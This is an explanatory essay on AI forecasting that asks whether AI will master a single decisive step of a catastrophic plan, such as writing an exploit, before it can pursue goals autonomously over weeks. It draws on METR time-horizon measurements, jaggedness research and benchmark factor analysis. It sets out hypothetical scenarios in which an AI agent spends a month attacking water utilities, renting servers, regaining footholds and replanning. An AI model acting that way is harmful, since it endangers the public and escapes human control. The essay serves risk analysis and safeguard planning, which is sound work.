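# Will AI master a single catastrophic step before it can pursue goals over weeks?

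## What exactly is being asked?

Forecasts about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) depend partly on which of two abilities arrives first. One is supplying a single missing piece of a catastrophic plan, such as a new way into a protected computer system or a fix for a failing laboratory procedure. The other is carrying out such a plan over weeks without anyone directing it. The order matters because defending against people who misuse AI requires different measures from defending against AI systems that pursue their own plans.

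A criminal group might spend a year preparing to shut down a country's water utilities. Its members choose the targets, write the damaging program and recruit people to launch it, but they still lack an exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorized access. One of them gives the problem to an AI system, which produces a working exploit in an afternoon and does nothing else.

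Now suppose that nobody has prepared anything, and an AI system spends a month trying to shut down the same utilities. It finds out what software they run, rents servers, gains a foothold, loses it when an administrator installs an update, and tries elsewhere. It keeps a record of what it still controls and drops the parts of the plan that no longer make sense. It also produces the exploit, which takes one afternoon of the month.

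In both cases the AI is an agent, a model joined to software that lets it use tools and act repeatedly toward a goal. The criminal group needed only single-step competence from it, the ability to perform a decisive step within one episode. A decisive step is the one action whose difficulty stops a harmful plan when everything else is in place. An episode is one bounded run of an AI system, after which it keeps no aim or memory of its own. The month-long campaign requires long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue one goal over weeks, keeping track of where things stand, recovering from errors and changing plans without a human steering.

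These definitions apply to the whole system, including the software around the model. If a program restarts a model every hour and gives it the notes from the previous hour, the run counts as one long episode because the goal carries over. If a person reads each result, decides what to do next and starts a new run, the person holds the goal, and the AI needs to be competent only at single steps, repeated many times. A month of hacking directed by a person in this way is little evidence about whether the AI can pursue a goal over weeks.

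AI systems exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easier, an unevenness that researchers call jaggedness. AI could therefore master a single catastrophic step long before it can pursue goals over weeks, or the reverse. The main reason to doubt such a gap is that a single dimension, the general capability factor, accounts for most differences between models across many tests, so a model that improves at one kind of work has usually improved at others.

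### Three meanings of "a single step"

People use "single step" in three ways, and forecasts change when a writer switches between them. It can mean one answer, where a model receives a question and returns text. It can mean one bounded episode, in which an agent may run programs, read the results and take hundreds of actions before it stops. It can also mean one part of a human plan, however much work that part involves.

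Suppose an expert needs three weeks, or about 120 working hours, to find and build the exploit the criminal group lacks. This work is one step in the group's plan. It may also be a single episode for an AI system, which can finish it in an afternoon. From the same event, a forecaster who counts steps will conclude that AI has learned to do one step, while a forecaster who counts human working hours will conclude that AI has completed a three-week task and will expect other three-week tasks to follow soon.

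In the laboratory case, by contrast, an expert sees within ten minutes what is wrong with a failing procedure, but those ten minutes draw on years of earlier work. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) measures AI systems against human experts who have a limited time to work. A commenter on the essay objected that the physicist Ed Witten could give one-second answers to questions in string theory that lay far beyond any AI of the day. The commenter had also spent a month or two designing an unusual laser sensor, and that work made it possible to list at once the consequences of any proposed change, including changes nobody had raised before.

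Ngo replied that the fair comparison is then the month of research, and that picking questions one expert happens to have studied biases the test. This settles how to score a benchmark, but a would-be attacker does not care whether the question was fair. For the laboratory correction, much depends on where the expert's knowledge came from. If it is in textbooks and papers, a model may have absorbed it in training, and ten minutes is a reasonable measure of the difficulty. If it comes from years at the bench that nobody wrote up, ten minutes is a large understatement.

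Single-step competence, as defined here, sets its limit by the episode. It leaves open how many human hours the work would have taken.

### How researchers measure the length of a task

The usual measure of length is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, built this measure. METR assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a second or so. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks against the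 clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no human times.

They then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The fit gives each agent a value of β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a value of h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

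Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With natural logarithms, a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86, and the curve then gives an agent a 12% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. Somebody who needs only one success, and loses little by failing, might therefore get it from an agent on a task far longer than that horizon.

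There are two reasons to be cautious about that figure. First, as one of the paper's main authors pointed out in writing for METR (2026), a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and the bottom of the data separately. Second, repeated attempts at a task are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with tasks in that last group.

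The METR note describes an agent's "time horizon" as the amount of serial human labour that the agent can replace half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Work that many people could split up and do at the same time is not serial, so METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, or a search for a few facts in an enormous text as a long one.

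That rule applies to the three-week exploit. If the expert spent the time checking hundreds of separate places for a flaw, the job is a short task repeated hundreds of times, and many brief AI runs could cover it. If each discovery changed what the expert had to look for next, the task really is three weeks long. Most real cases probably mix the two, and we can't tell the proportions from the three-week figure alone.

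A task's length also depends on which human is timed. On a small set of METR's own software repairs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer three weeks could take a maintainer three days, or less than one. METR therefore advises reading its durations as the time a new hire or freelancer would need.

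Horizons also differ between kinds of work. The METR note puts them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. They vary within software too. METR mostly uses verifiable tasks, whose success a program can check quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 agents would have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It put the 90% horizon at hours or days. Saying that "AI has a horizon of a month" therefore means little without specifying the type of task and the success rate.

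METR called time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using in May 2026. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

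### A long task and a long-held goal

Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. An agent with a 50% horizon of 167 hours would be remarkable, but it still might not be able to run the campaign against the water utilities.

In a METR test, the agent receives a fully specified goal in writing, a set of tools and a definite standard of success. It works until it finishes or uses up its allotted time and computation, and nobody changes the environment during the run to thwart it. By contrast, an agent carrying out a month-long attack has a loose goal ("shut them down") and no grader to report its progress. Defenders respond to the attack, and the agent must notice for itself when an approach has stopped working.

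METR's staff acknowledge this gap. All the tasks in the suite that the note describes are self-contained, while most of the months-long work people do involves other people. The note's author asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI could replace someone who works for three years with ordinary feedback from a manager, or someone who works that long with none. The author thinks this question has no right answer, because no task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a human. A rising time horizon is evidence of growing long-horizon agency, but that evidence gets weaker as the horizon gets longer.

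Running for a long time does not by itself show that a system has long-horizon agency, which requires the ability to recover from problems and replan as well as persistence. A simple script can check a web page every hour for ten years, but it cannot recover if the page's address changes.

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that nobody has a special skill of planning for twenty years. People break a large project into stages, work on the current one, and use memory, organisation and the ability to learn new skills to connect the stages. The group's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook by writing the site, then raising money, then hiring, with at most a vague plan for the whole. If that is right, much of what looks like long-horizon agency is a set of shorter skills plus the skills that connect them, and the gap between mastering a single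 catastrophic step and pursuing goals over weeks could close quickly once AI agents acquire the connecting skills.

Researchers use two quantities to describe how agents fail at long tasks. Step accuracy is the probability that an agent gets one step of a longer task right. The hazard rate is the chance of fatal failure per unit of task length, given that the agent has not yet failed. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can have mediocre step accuracy but a low hazard rate, because few of its errors are fatal.

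### What makes a step decisive

Whether a step is decisive depends on the rest of the plan. If a plan has five stages that must all work, and each independently has a 50% chance of working, the plan has about a 3% chance of success (0.5⁵). An AI system that makes one stage certain to work doubles that to about 6%, which still leaves about a 94% chance of failure.

Now suppose four stages are certain to succeed and the fifth has a 1% chance, so the whole plan has a 1% chance. By making that same stage certain, the same AI system raises the plan's chance of success from 1% to 100%.

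Perfecting a step that has probability p of success multiplies the whole plan's chance of success by 1/p, whatever the other steps look like. But a large multiplier doesn't mean the plan is likely to succeed. If four steps each have a 50% chance and the fifth has a 1% chance, perfecting the fifth raises the plan's chance a hundredfold, but only from 0.06% to 6%. A step is decisive when its own probability is very low and the product of the others is high.

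A test of an AI system therefore cannot show by itself that a step is decisive. An exploit may be the last thing a well-organised group needs but nearly worthless to someone who has nothing else ready. Whether the step is decisive also depends on who is trying, what they already have, and how many such people there are.

The arithmetic is a simplification, and it errs in both directions. Stages are rarely independent. A group that cannot get one difficult stage to work is often short of skill generally, so its other stages are probably weaker than it believes, and fixing that one helps less than the formula suggests. On the other hand, a stage with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in a hundred independent attempts about 63% of the time. If attempts are easy to repeat, that stage was never what stopped the plan, though it may well be if each attempt takes a month or risks arrest.

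### Where the question comes from

The idea that tasks have a "horizon" entered AI forecasting as a point about how much computation training takes. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, tried to estimate how much it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. One of the most important inputs was the "effective horizon length", which is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. In an interview with Filan (2021), she described it more simply as how long one does things in series before learning whether one has succeeded. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that plays the strategy game StarCraft may get it only after a ten-minute match. Under natural selection, the feedback comes after an animal's lifetime.

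Cotra distinguished noisy feedback from feedback that comes only at the end of a long chain of actions. Developers can average out noise by processing more examples in parallel, but this does not help when feedback is delayed, so somebody has to invent intermediate rewards. By this reasoning, long-horizon skills cost more to train and should come later. Two years later, Cotra was less sure of the premise. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her forecast earlier, partly because training on short tasks might be enough.

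In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied the distinction to goals instead of training. For them, a short-term goal ends in a product that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They expected AI to have its advantage in short-term goals.

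Ngo's 2023 essay defines a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short passage, while a one-month AGI would found a company or supervise a large project. Ngo called staying coherent over time a very difficult problem that people still struggle with. Kwa and colleagues credit him with the idea of measuring AI by human time, and AI Futures Project traces its usage to him more than to Cotra.

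But a single t doesn't work well for asking which ability comes first. The t-AGI scale gives one task length for most cognitive work, while anyone who expects AI to master the decisive step long before it can pursue goals over weeks is claiming that this length differs greatly between kinds of work. Ngo granted part of this in the discussion under his essay, saying he did not expect AI to master all one-month tasks at the same time, only closer together than people would otherwise suppose.

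### How long a lead would count as "well before"

A lead of a few months is short by industry standards. METR added GPT-5 to its log of results in August 2025, GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 that April. If AI mastered the catastrophic step three or four months before it could pursue goals over weeks, the two abilities might be only one model version apart, and the same safeguards would have to cover both. A lead of two or three years would leave time to repair software, screen purchases of laboratory materials and pass laws before the second danger arose.

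Measuring the lead requires choosing a start date and an end date. The start could be when an AI system first performs a decisive step, or when it can do so reliably. It could also be when a developer's unreleased model has the ability, or when people outside the company can use it. Computer security and biology may have different start dates, in which case there are two leads to estimate. The end date depends on what success rate, over how many weeks, counts as long-horizon agency.

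The answer determines whether misuse by people comes before AI systems that carry out long plans of their own. If misuse comes years earlier, the early danger depends on someone obtaining the model, making the request and coordinating the other stages of the plan, and companies and police can intervene at each of those points. Developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. With a lead of years, a threshold based on weeks of independent work would trigger those safeguards too late. If the lead is only months, refusing bad requests and monitoring accounts would still be worth doing, but developers would also need, at nearly the same time, ways to contain a system that no one is directing.

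## Why might the decisive step come first?

The case for the decisive step coming first depends on AI abilities being jagged, meaning that AI is strong at the kind of work decisive steps require but weak at the kind needed to keep a long project going. If AI systems were equally good at everything, a system that could find the exploit a criminal group lacks could also rent the servers, keep the records and run the attack by itself.

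Suppose a plan has five stages. The people behind it have a 90% chance of completing each of the first four and a 1% chance of completing the fifth. An AI system has a 20% chance at each of the first four and a 60% chance at the fifth. Working alone, the people succeed 0.7% of the time and the AI 0.1% of the time. If the people hand the fifth stage to the AI, the plan succeeds 39% of the time. *On Jaggedness* (2026) models economic output in the same way, multiplying together the better of the human and AI scores on each task. The essay defines an AI as having low agency if it is much worse than people at any task in the sequence. An AI could therefore make a human plan dangerous while still being very unlikely to succeed at the plan alone.

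The essay also offers a counterargument. It predicts that people will construct new sequences of tasks that AI does well, just as firms reorganise jobs around a new machine. A plan made up only of such tasks would not need the human group. Jaggedness may therefore prevent an AI from carrying out one plan for years but still leave it able to carry out another.

### The jagged frontier of 2023

Researchers first measured jaggedness under that name in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of a working paper released in September 2023. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short course in prompting. About half of the consultants did 18 small tasks to devise and market a new shoe. The others used a company's spreadsheet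 and interview notes to recommend which of its brands to invest in.

On the shoe tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the work than those without it, and did it about 25% faster. Graders rated the quality of their work 30% higher if they had GPT-4 alone and 34% higher if they had also taken the course. On the brand case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had also taken the course. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong.

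The researchers looked for a case that GPT-4 would get wrong and revised it after trial runs, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cases are. It also tested people using AI, not AI on its own. More importantly for the order of the two abilities, the brand case was short, taking consultants without AI 38 minutes on average. It was difficult because details in the interviews changed what the spreadsheet seemed to show. Dell’Acqua and colleagues found that AI's abilities were uneven among short tasks, so expecting its weaknesses to lie in long ones would require a separate argument about length.

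### Training works best where checking is quick

One such argument is that reinforcement learning is better suited to short tasks with easily checked results. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or person scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a great many scores. Software can check whether an exploit gives access to a test copy of the target program, or check a formal mathematical proof line by line. If an attempt and its check take ten minutes, one machine can produce 4,320 scores in thirty days. A month-long project produces one score in that time, with little indication of which of its thousands of decisions were good.

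Barak and Edelman put this mathematically. Suppose a system gets a reward only after H actions, and each action has a probability q of leading to a dead end. An attempt then succeeds with probability (1 − q)^H. If q is 10%, an attempt of 10 actions succeeds 35% of the time, while an attempt of 100 actions succeeds about once in 38,000 tries. Nearly every long attempt scores zero, so training cannot favor the better ones over the worse.

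When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. By 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI developer whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, was attributing jaggedness partly to this kind of training, saying that language models "spike" in ability near the subjects where training can use automatic checks. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) suggest that such training may make models more uneven. They don't test this, but offer it as a possibility for developers to investigate.

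This argument is much stronger for exploits than for laboratory work. Testing a proposed fix to a failing laboratory procedure requires running the procedure again, which takes time, materials and trained staff. *The Shape of AI*, a post on Ethan Mollick's blog One Useful Thing, describes a similar obstacle in medicine. AI may identify promising drugs much faster than older methods, but researchers still have to recruit patients for a clinical trial, dose them and wait for results. If AI's lead on decisive steps comes from quick checking, that lead should be longer in computer security than in biology.

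The formula also assumes that no reward arrives before the end, so the intermediate rewards Cotra discussed would avoid much of the problem. Barak and Edelman themselves expected developers to use short objectives even for models that would later act over long periods. A shortage of month-long training runs would therefore delay long-horizon agency only if the skills models learn on short tasks don't carry over to long ones.

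### Wide knowledge and little memory

AI systems have also read far more than any person could, but they learn poorly on the job. Barak and Edelman estimate that an average worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year. They expected developers to train future models on about a trillion tokens, which would take that worker 500,000 years to read or hear (the essay says 5 million, apparently a slip in the division).

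*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the history of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% on it and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, the leading models had passed the experts. A single model can also apply knowledge from several fields to the same problem, while an expert's advantage is usually confined to one field.

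Most of this learning stops when training does. Margondai and colleagues note that models in use cannot keep learning as people do, and that training them on a series of new things tends to damage what they learned earlier. One Useful Thing calls the lack of lasting memory a major source of jaggedness. Someone who has spent three weeks inside a company's network has learned its habits, including many they never wrote down, whereas a model has only its training and whatever notes and recent text the software around it supplies.

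This imbalance makes a decisive step more likely to come first if the step is hard because of the knowledge it requires. A team might take months to find a flaw that is obvious to anyone who knows two specialised literatures, if no member knows both. A model that knows both could find it in one episode and would not need to remember anything afterwards.

Mollick describes a benign case of the same kind. Researchers had GPT-4.1 reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine all the good studies on a medical question. With their support, it did in two days work that they estimated would take humans twelve years, screening more than 146,000 citations and making fewer errors than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email study authors to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. Most of the twelve years consisted of reading that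 many people could have divided among themselves, so the result shows enormous capacity for bounded work but is little evidence of whether AI can pursue a goal over weeks.

RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, allows a more direct comparison. According to Stanford's AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, every model had some runs that fell into loops of failure and never recovered. The researchers found no clear link between these failures and how much text the models could hold at once, which suggests that more memory alone would not have prevented them. Both results come from systems built in 2025 or earlier, and agents have changed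 a great deal since.

The argument from memory has two weaknesses. Notes passed from one run to the next can partly substitute for memory, though only tests can establish how much of three weeks' experience they can hold. And if the missing knowledge is hands-on lab experience that nobody wrote up, a model won't have learned it from its half a million years' worth of reading.

Morris and colleagues argue that complex catastrophic actions seldom depend on one narrow skill. Planning a biological attack or exploiting a computer system, for example, takes a combination of reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge. A model that can do the decisive step may therefore already be good at many other things. But they accept that a system with very uneven abilities might instead lack the breadth to carry out a complex plan, and still need people to fill the gaps.

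### One success against a hundred

Even without any difference in training or memory, the two abilities have different standards of success. A decisive step that someone can check needs to work once. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of producing a working exploit on each try. Over 100 independent tries, its chance of producing at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

Now suppose an agent gets each step of a long project right 99% of the time, and the project needs all 100 steps. Its chance of finishing is

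0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%.

An agent whose exploits fail nineteen times in twenty will almost certainly produce one that works if it can keep trying. But even an agent that hardly ever makes a mistake will fail at most long projects, because they have many steps and a single mistake can ruin them. *On Jaggedness* makes the same distinction, saying that an AI's best performance matters most where one success is enough.

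The 99.4% holds only if the tries are independent, but agents tend to fail at the same tasks repeatedly, as METR's GPT-5 runs showed. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks eight times and succeeded in about a fifth of all runs. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10 and had mixed results on the other 35. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, about 18% of the tasks would have given eight identical results, but 73% did. Stronger agents may repeat themselves less, but an average success rate hides large differences between tasks.

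A 5% average could therefore mean that an agent always solves one exploit problem in twenty and never solves the other nineteen. A hundred tries at a given problem would then be no more likely to succeed than one. The truth probably lies somewhere between this and full independence. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) assumes that an agent's chance of success varies from task to task around the average, with a variance one tenth of the largest possible. Under the beta distribution that METR uses, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries drops from 99.4% to about 69%. METR chose the one-tenth figure for illustration and did not measure it.

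Variation of this kind also makes the long project look easier. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when runs share hidden conditions, at least one success is less likely than if the runs were independent, and success in every run is more likely. Steps in a project can share conditions too. An agent that understands a company's software will get most of the steps right, while one that misunderstands it will keep making mistakes. If 100 steps have an average success rate of 99%, applying METR's illustrative variance raises the chance of getting them all right from 37% to about 79%, above the 69% for the exploit.

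The calculation shows that a modest departure from independence can remove the whole advantage that retries seemed to give. It doesn't show that the order is reversed, because nobody measured the 5% or the 99%, and the steps of a varied project may have less in common than repeated attempts at one problem. The 37% also depends on the assumption that every mistake is fatal. If its steps were independent, an agent that noticed and repaired nine in ten of its mistakes would finish the project about 90% of the time.

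Retries are useful only if someone can tell which one worked. Suppose a check accepts every working answer but also passes 5% of the broken ones. In 100 tries, an agent with a 5% success rate produces about five working answers, and the check also passes nearly five broken ones, so an answer that passes has about an even chance of being broken. Testing on a private copy of the software will usually show which exploits work, but each candidate for a laboratory correction may need its own experiment.

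A failed attempt can also prevent the attacker from trying again. Barak and Edelman point out that a system learning chess can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. Suppose each failed attempt on a live network has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt would then succeed only 34% of the time, however many attempts it is willing to make. The attacker can avoid this by rehearsing on a copy, if it can get one that closely matches the real target. Retries therefore help most with steps that are private and easy to repeat and check, and many of the steps where real plans fail have none of these properties.

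### Does AI's advantage fade over long horizons?

Barak and Edelman think intelligence itself gives less of an advantage over long horizons, because events further in the future are harder to predict. This is a stronger claim than that long tasks are hard to train for. Weather forecasting is one of their examples. An elaborate model predicts the next few days much better than a simple one, but it loses that advantage further out, where more computing power brings little improvement.

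Barak and Edelman draw some of their evidence from human careers. On the Swedish army's entrance tests, men who later became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Future chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, and future mayors about 0.6, although the chief executives went on to earn three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if long-term decisions mainly required fast and accurate handling of information, societies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers. They conclude that AI engineers will be much more useful than AI chief executives, and that people assisted by short-term AI could compete with an AI that has long-term plans.

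The career data support this only weakly. People are elected or appointed to run companies through connections, ambition and luck as well as ability, so the average score of those who hold a job doesn't show how much a higher score would help them do it. Barak and Edelman allow that companies might do better with cleverer executives, but think this unlikely given how much companies already pay them. A reader of the essay also disputed its view that scientists and engineers have short-term goals. The reader cited the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Nobody could be sure that his approach would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

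Their conclusion is also about AI's advantage over people, not about which ability comes first. They predict that AI will have little advantage in long-term strategy, but an AI system could spend a month attacking a water utility without one. If it planned only as well as a competent criminal, it would still have long-horizon agency. A month is also short by their standards, since their examples of long-term goals include raising a company's value over a decade. Skill may still help almost as much over a few weeks of hacking as it does over an afternoon. The essay gives a reason to expect AI to outperform people most on short tasks, but only a weak reason to expect a long wait before it can carry out a month-long attack.

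### Weak spots close

All the evidence for jaggedness comes from tests of particular models, and later models have overcome many of the weaknesses those tests found. Margondai and colleagues find that, where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to matching or beating it in one to two years, though they count mainly bounded tasks with clear standards. Some weaknesses have shrunk faster. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, Morris and colleagues put the human average at 64%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%.

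Results on the RE-Bench tasks have moved in the same direction. METR's note lists four tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in at most half of its runs. The next version, Opus 4.6, succeeded in every run on three of them and in 86% of runs on the fourth.

Mollick argues that such changes can be abrupt because a system works only as well as its worst part, so a single weakness can hold back a whole kind of work. AI companies concentrate on that weakness, and when they fix it, all the work it held back becomes possible at once. He calls such a weakness a "reverse salient", a term the historian Thomas Hughes used for the one problem on which progress in early electrical systems had stalled. Mollick's example is slide presentations. Models had summarised documents well for over a year, but their slides stayed dull until Google released an image generator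 good enough to draw them.

If poor memory is the main thing keeping agents from pursuing goals over weeks, better memory could let them do so within a release or two, with little warning from earlier results. Fixing memory could also just expose another weakness. Mollick expects that pattern to continue, with each jump in ability leaving new tasks that still need people.

It is unclear whether models are becoming more even overall. *On Jaggedness* asserts that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, but gives no measurements. Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, with each score expressed relative to human performance. In their worked example, the index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the example uses only two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and a mathematics competition. Gemini 3 Pro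 scored 14.25 out of 15 in the competition, so it had almost no room to pull further ahead there, and the index was bound to fall once its ARC-AGI-1 score improved.

The list of weaknesses that AI has overcome is a biased sample. It comes mostly from benchmarks, which consist of bounded tasks that can be marked. Training should be most effective on such tasks because results can be checked quickly. METR describes the RE-Bench tasks as optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 seems especially good at solving. Progress has been slower in the physical world, where Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. The speed with which models caught up on GPQA is therefore not good evidence that agents will achieve month-long goals in two years' time, although their failure at such goals this year is also poor evidence that they will still fail then.

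## Why might depth and persistence advance together?

For AI to master a catastrophic step long before it can pursue goals over weeks, it would have to improve at hard problems without improving much at sustained work. There are four separate reasons to doubt this. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Some hard problems take persistence to solve. Long projects may consist mostly of short ones, and developers may train both abilities with the same methods.

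### One factor behind many tests

Researchers use principal component analysis to look for a general capability factor. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and put all the columns on the same scale. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

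The usual measure of a component's importance is its share of the variance, or how much of the spread in scores it explains. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If every pair among four tests has a correlation of 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in standardized scores. It would explain 25% even if the four tests were unrelated. That baseline falls as tests are added, so a given share is stronger evidence that the tests are related when it comes from more tests.

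Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 models on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component, roughly an average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised reasoning and the third programming, and the three together explained about 97%. The researchers also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on non-agentic tests, using a formula they had fitted only to much weaker models. This suggests that working as an agent draws on the same abilities as answering questions, at least for the short tasks that agents could attempt then.

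The evidence from newer tests is more mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component explains about half the variance in scores on tests created since 2023. The second component contrasts agentic tests, such as operating a computer or running a factory in a video game, with tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores lowest.

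This second component seems to separate many-step work from hard individual problems, as a long gap would require. But it is only borderline statistically significant. It also can't simply measure how well a model solves hard problems, because the much weaker GPT-4o mini is next to GPT-5 at the mathematical end.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found signs that the general factor is splitting into separate factors. On four tests, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. A second factor seemed to separate depth of search, which helps with hard mathematics, from breadth of recall.

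If that split is real, models could become very good at hard steps while their other abilities lag. However, Krakauer had only four models from the last period and treats the result as suggestive. Analyzing four models can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Some of the tests had also become too easy to distinguish the best models, which can lower correlations even if the underlying abilities haven't changed.

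The high correlations come largely from comparing old models with new ones, so they don't by themselves show that improving one ability improves another. Among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones are better at arithmetic because both height and arithmetic improve with age, but teaching a child fractions doesn't make the child taller. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. It warns that tests covering models from many years, such as METR's, will show higher correlations because abilities improve together over time.

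Epoch AI's post on Claudiness offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so developers cannot improve one skill without improving the rest. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The post takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

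If the link between depth and persistence is fundamental, a gap between them would be hard to sustain. If the link depends on what developers choose to invest in, a gap would last as long as they invested in one ability and neglected the other, and the neglected ability might be the one needed for the decisive step. Many companies will pay for an agent that can finish a long software project, but probably far fewer will pay for one that can troubleshoot an obscure laboratory procedure.

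### From an index to a time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models that took different tests on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a test is

σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. They estimated these values from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 tests. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do.

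They then compared each model's capability with the logarithm of its METR time horizon. Capability explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), while GPQA scores alone explained 75%. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs much like some of METR's tasks, predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average every time. A broad average therefore predicted time horizons on software tasks better than a test of software work did, as one would expect from a general factor.

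When the index was launched, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the same rule for the 80% horizon. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the rule implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every 4.3 months.

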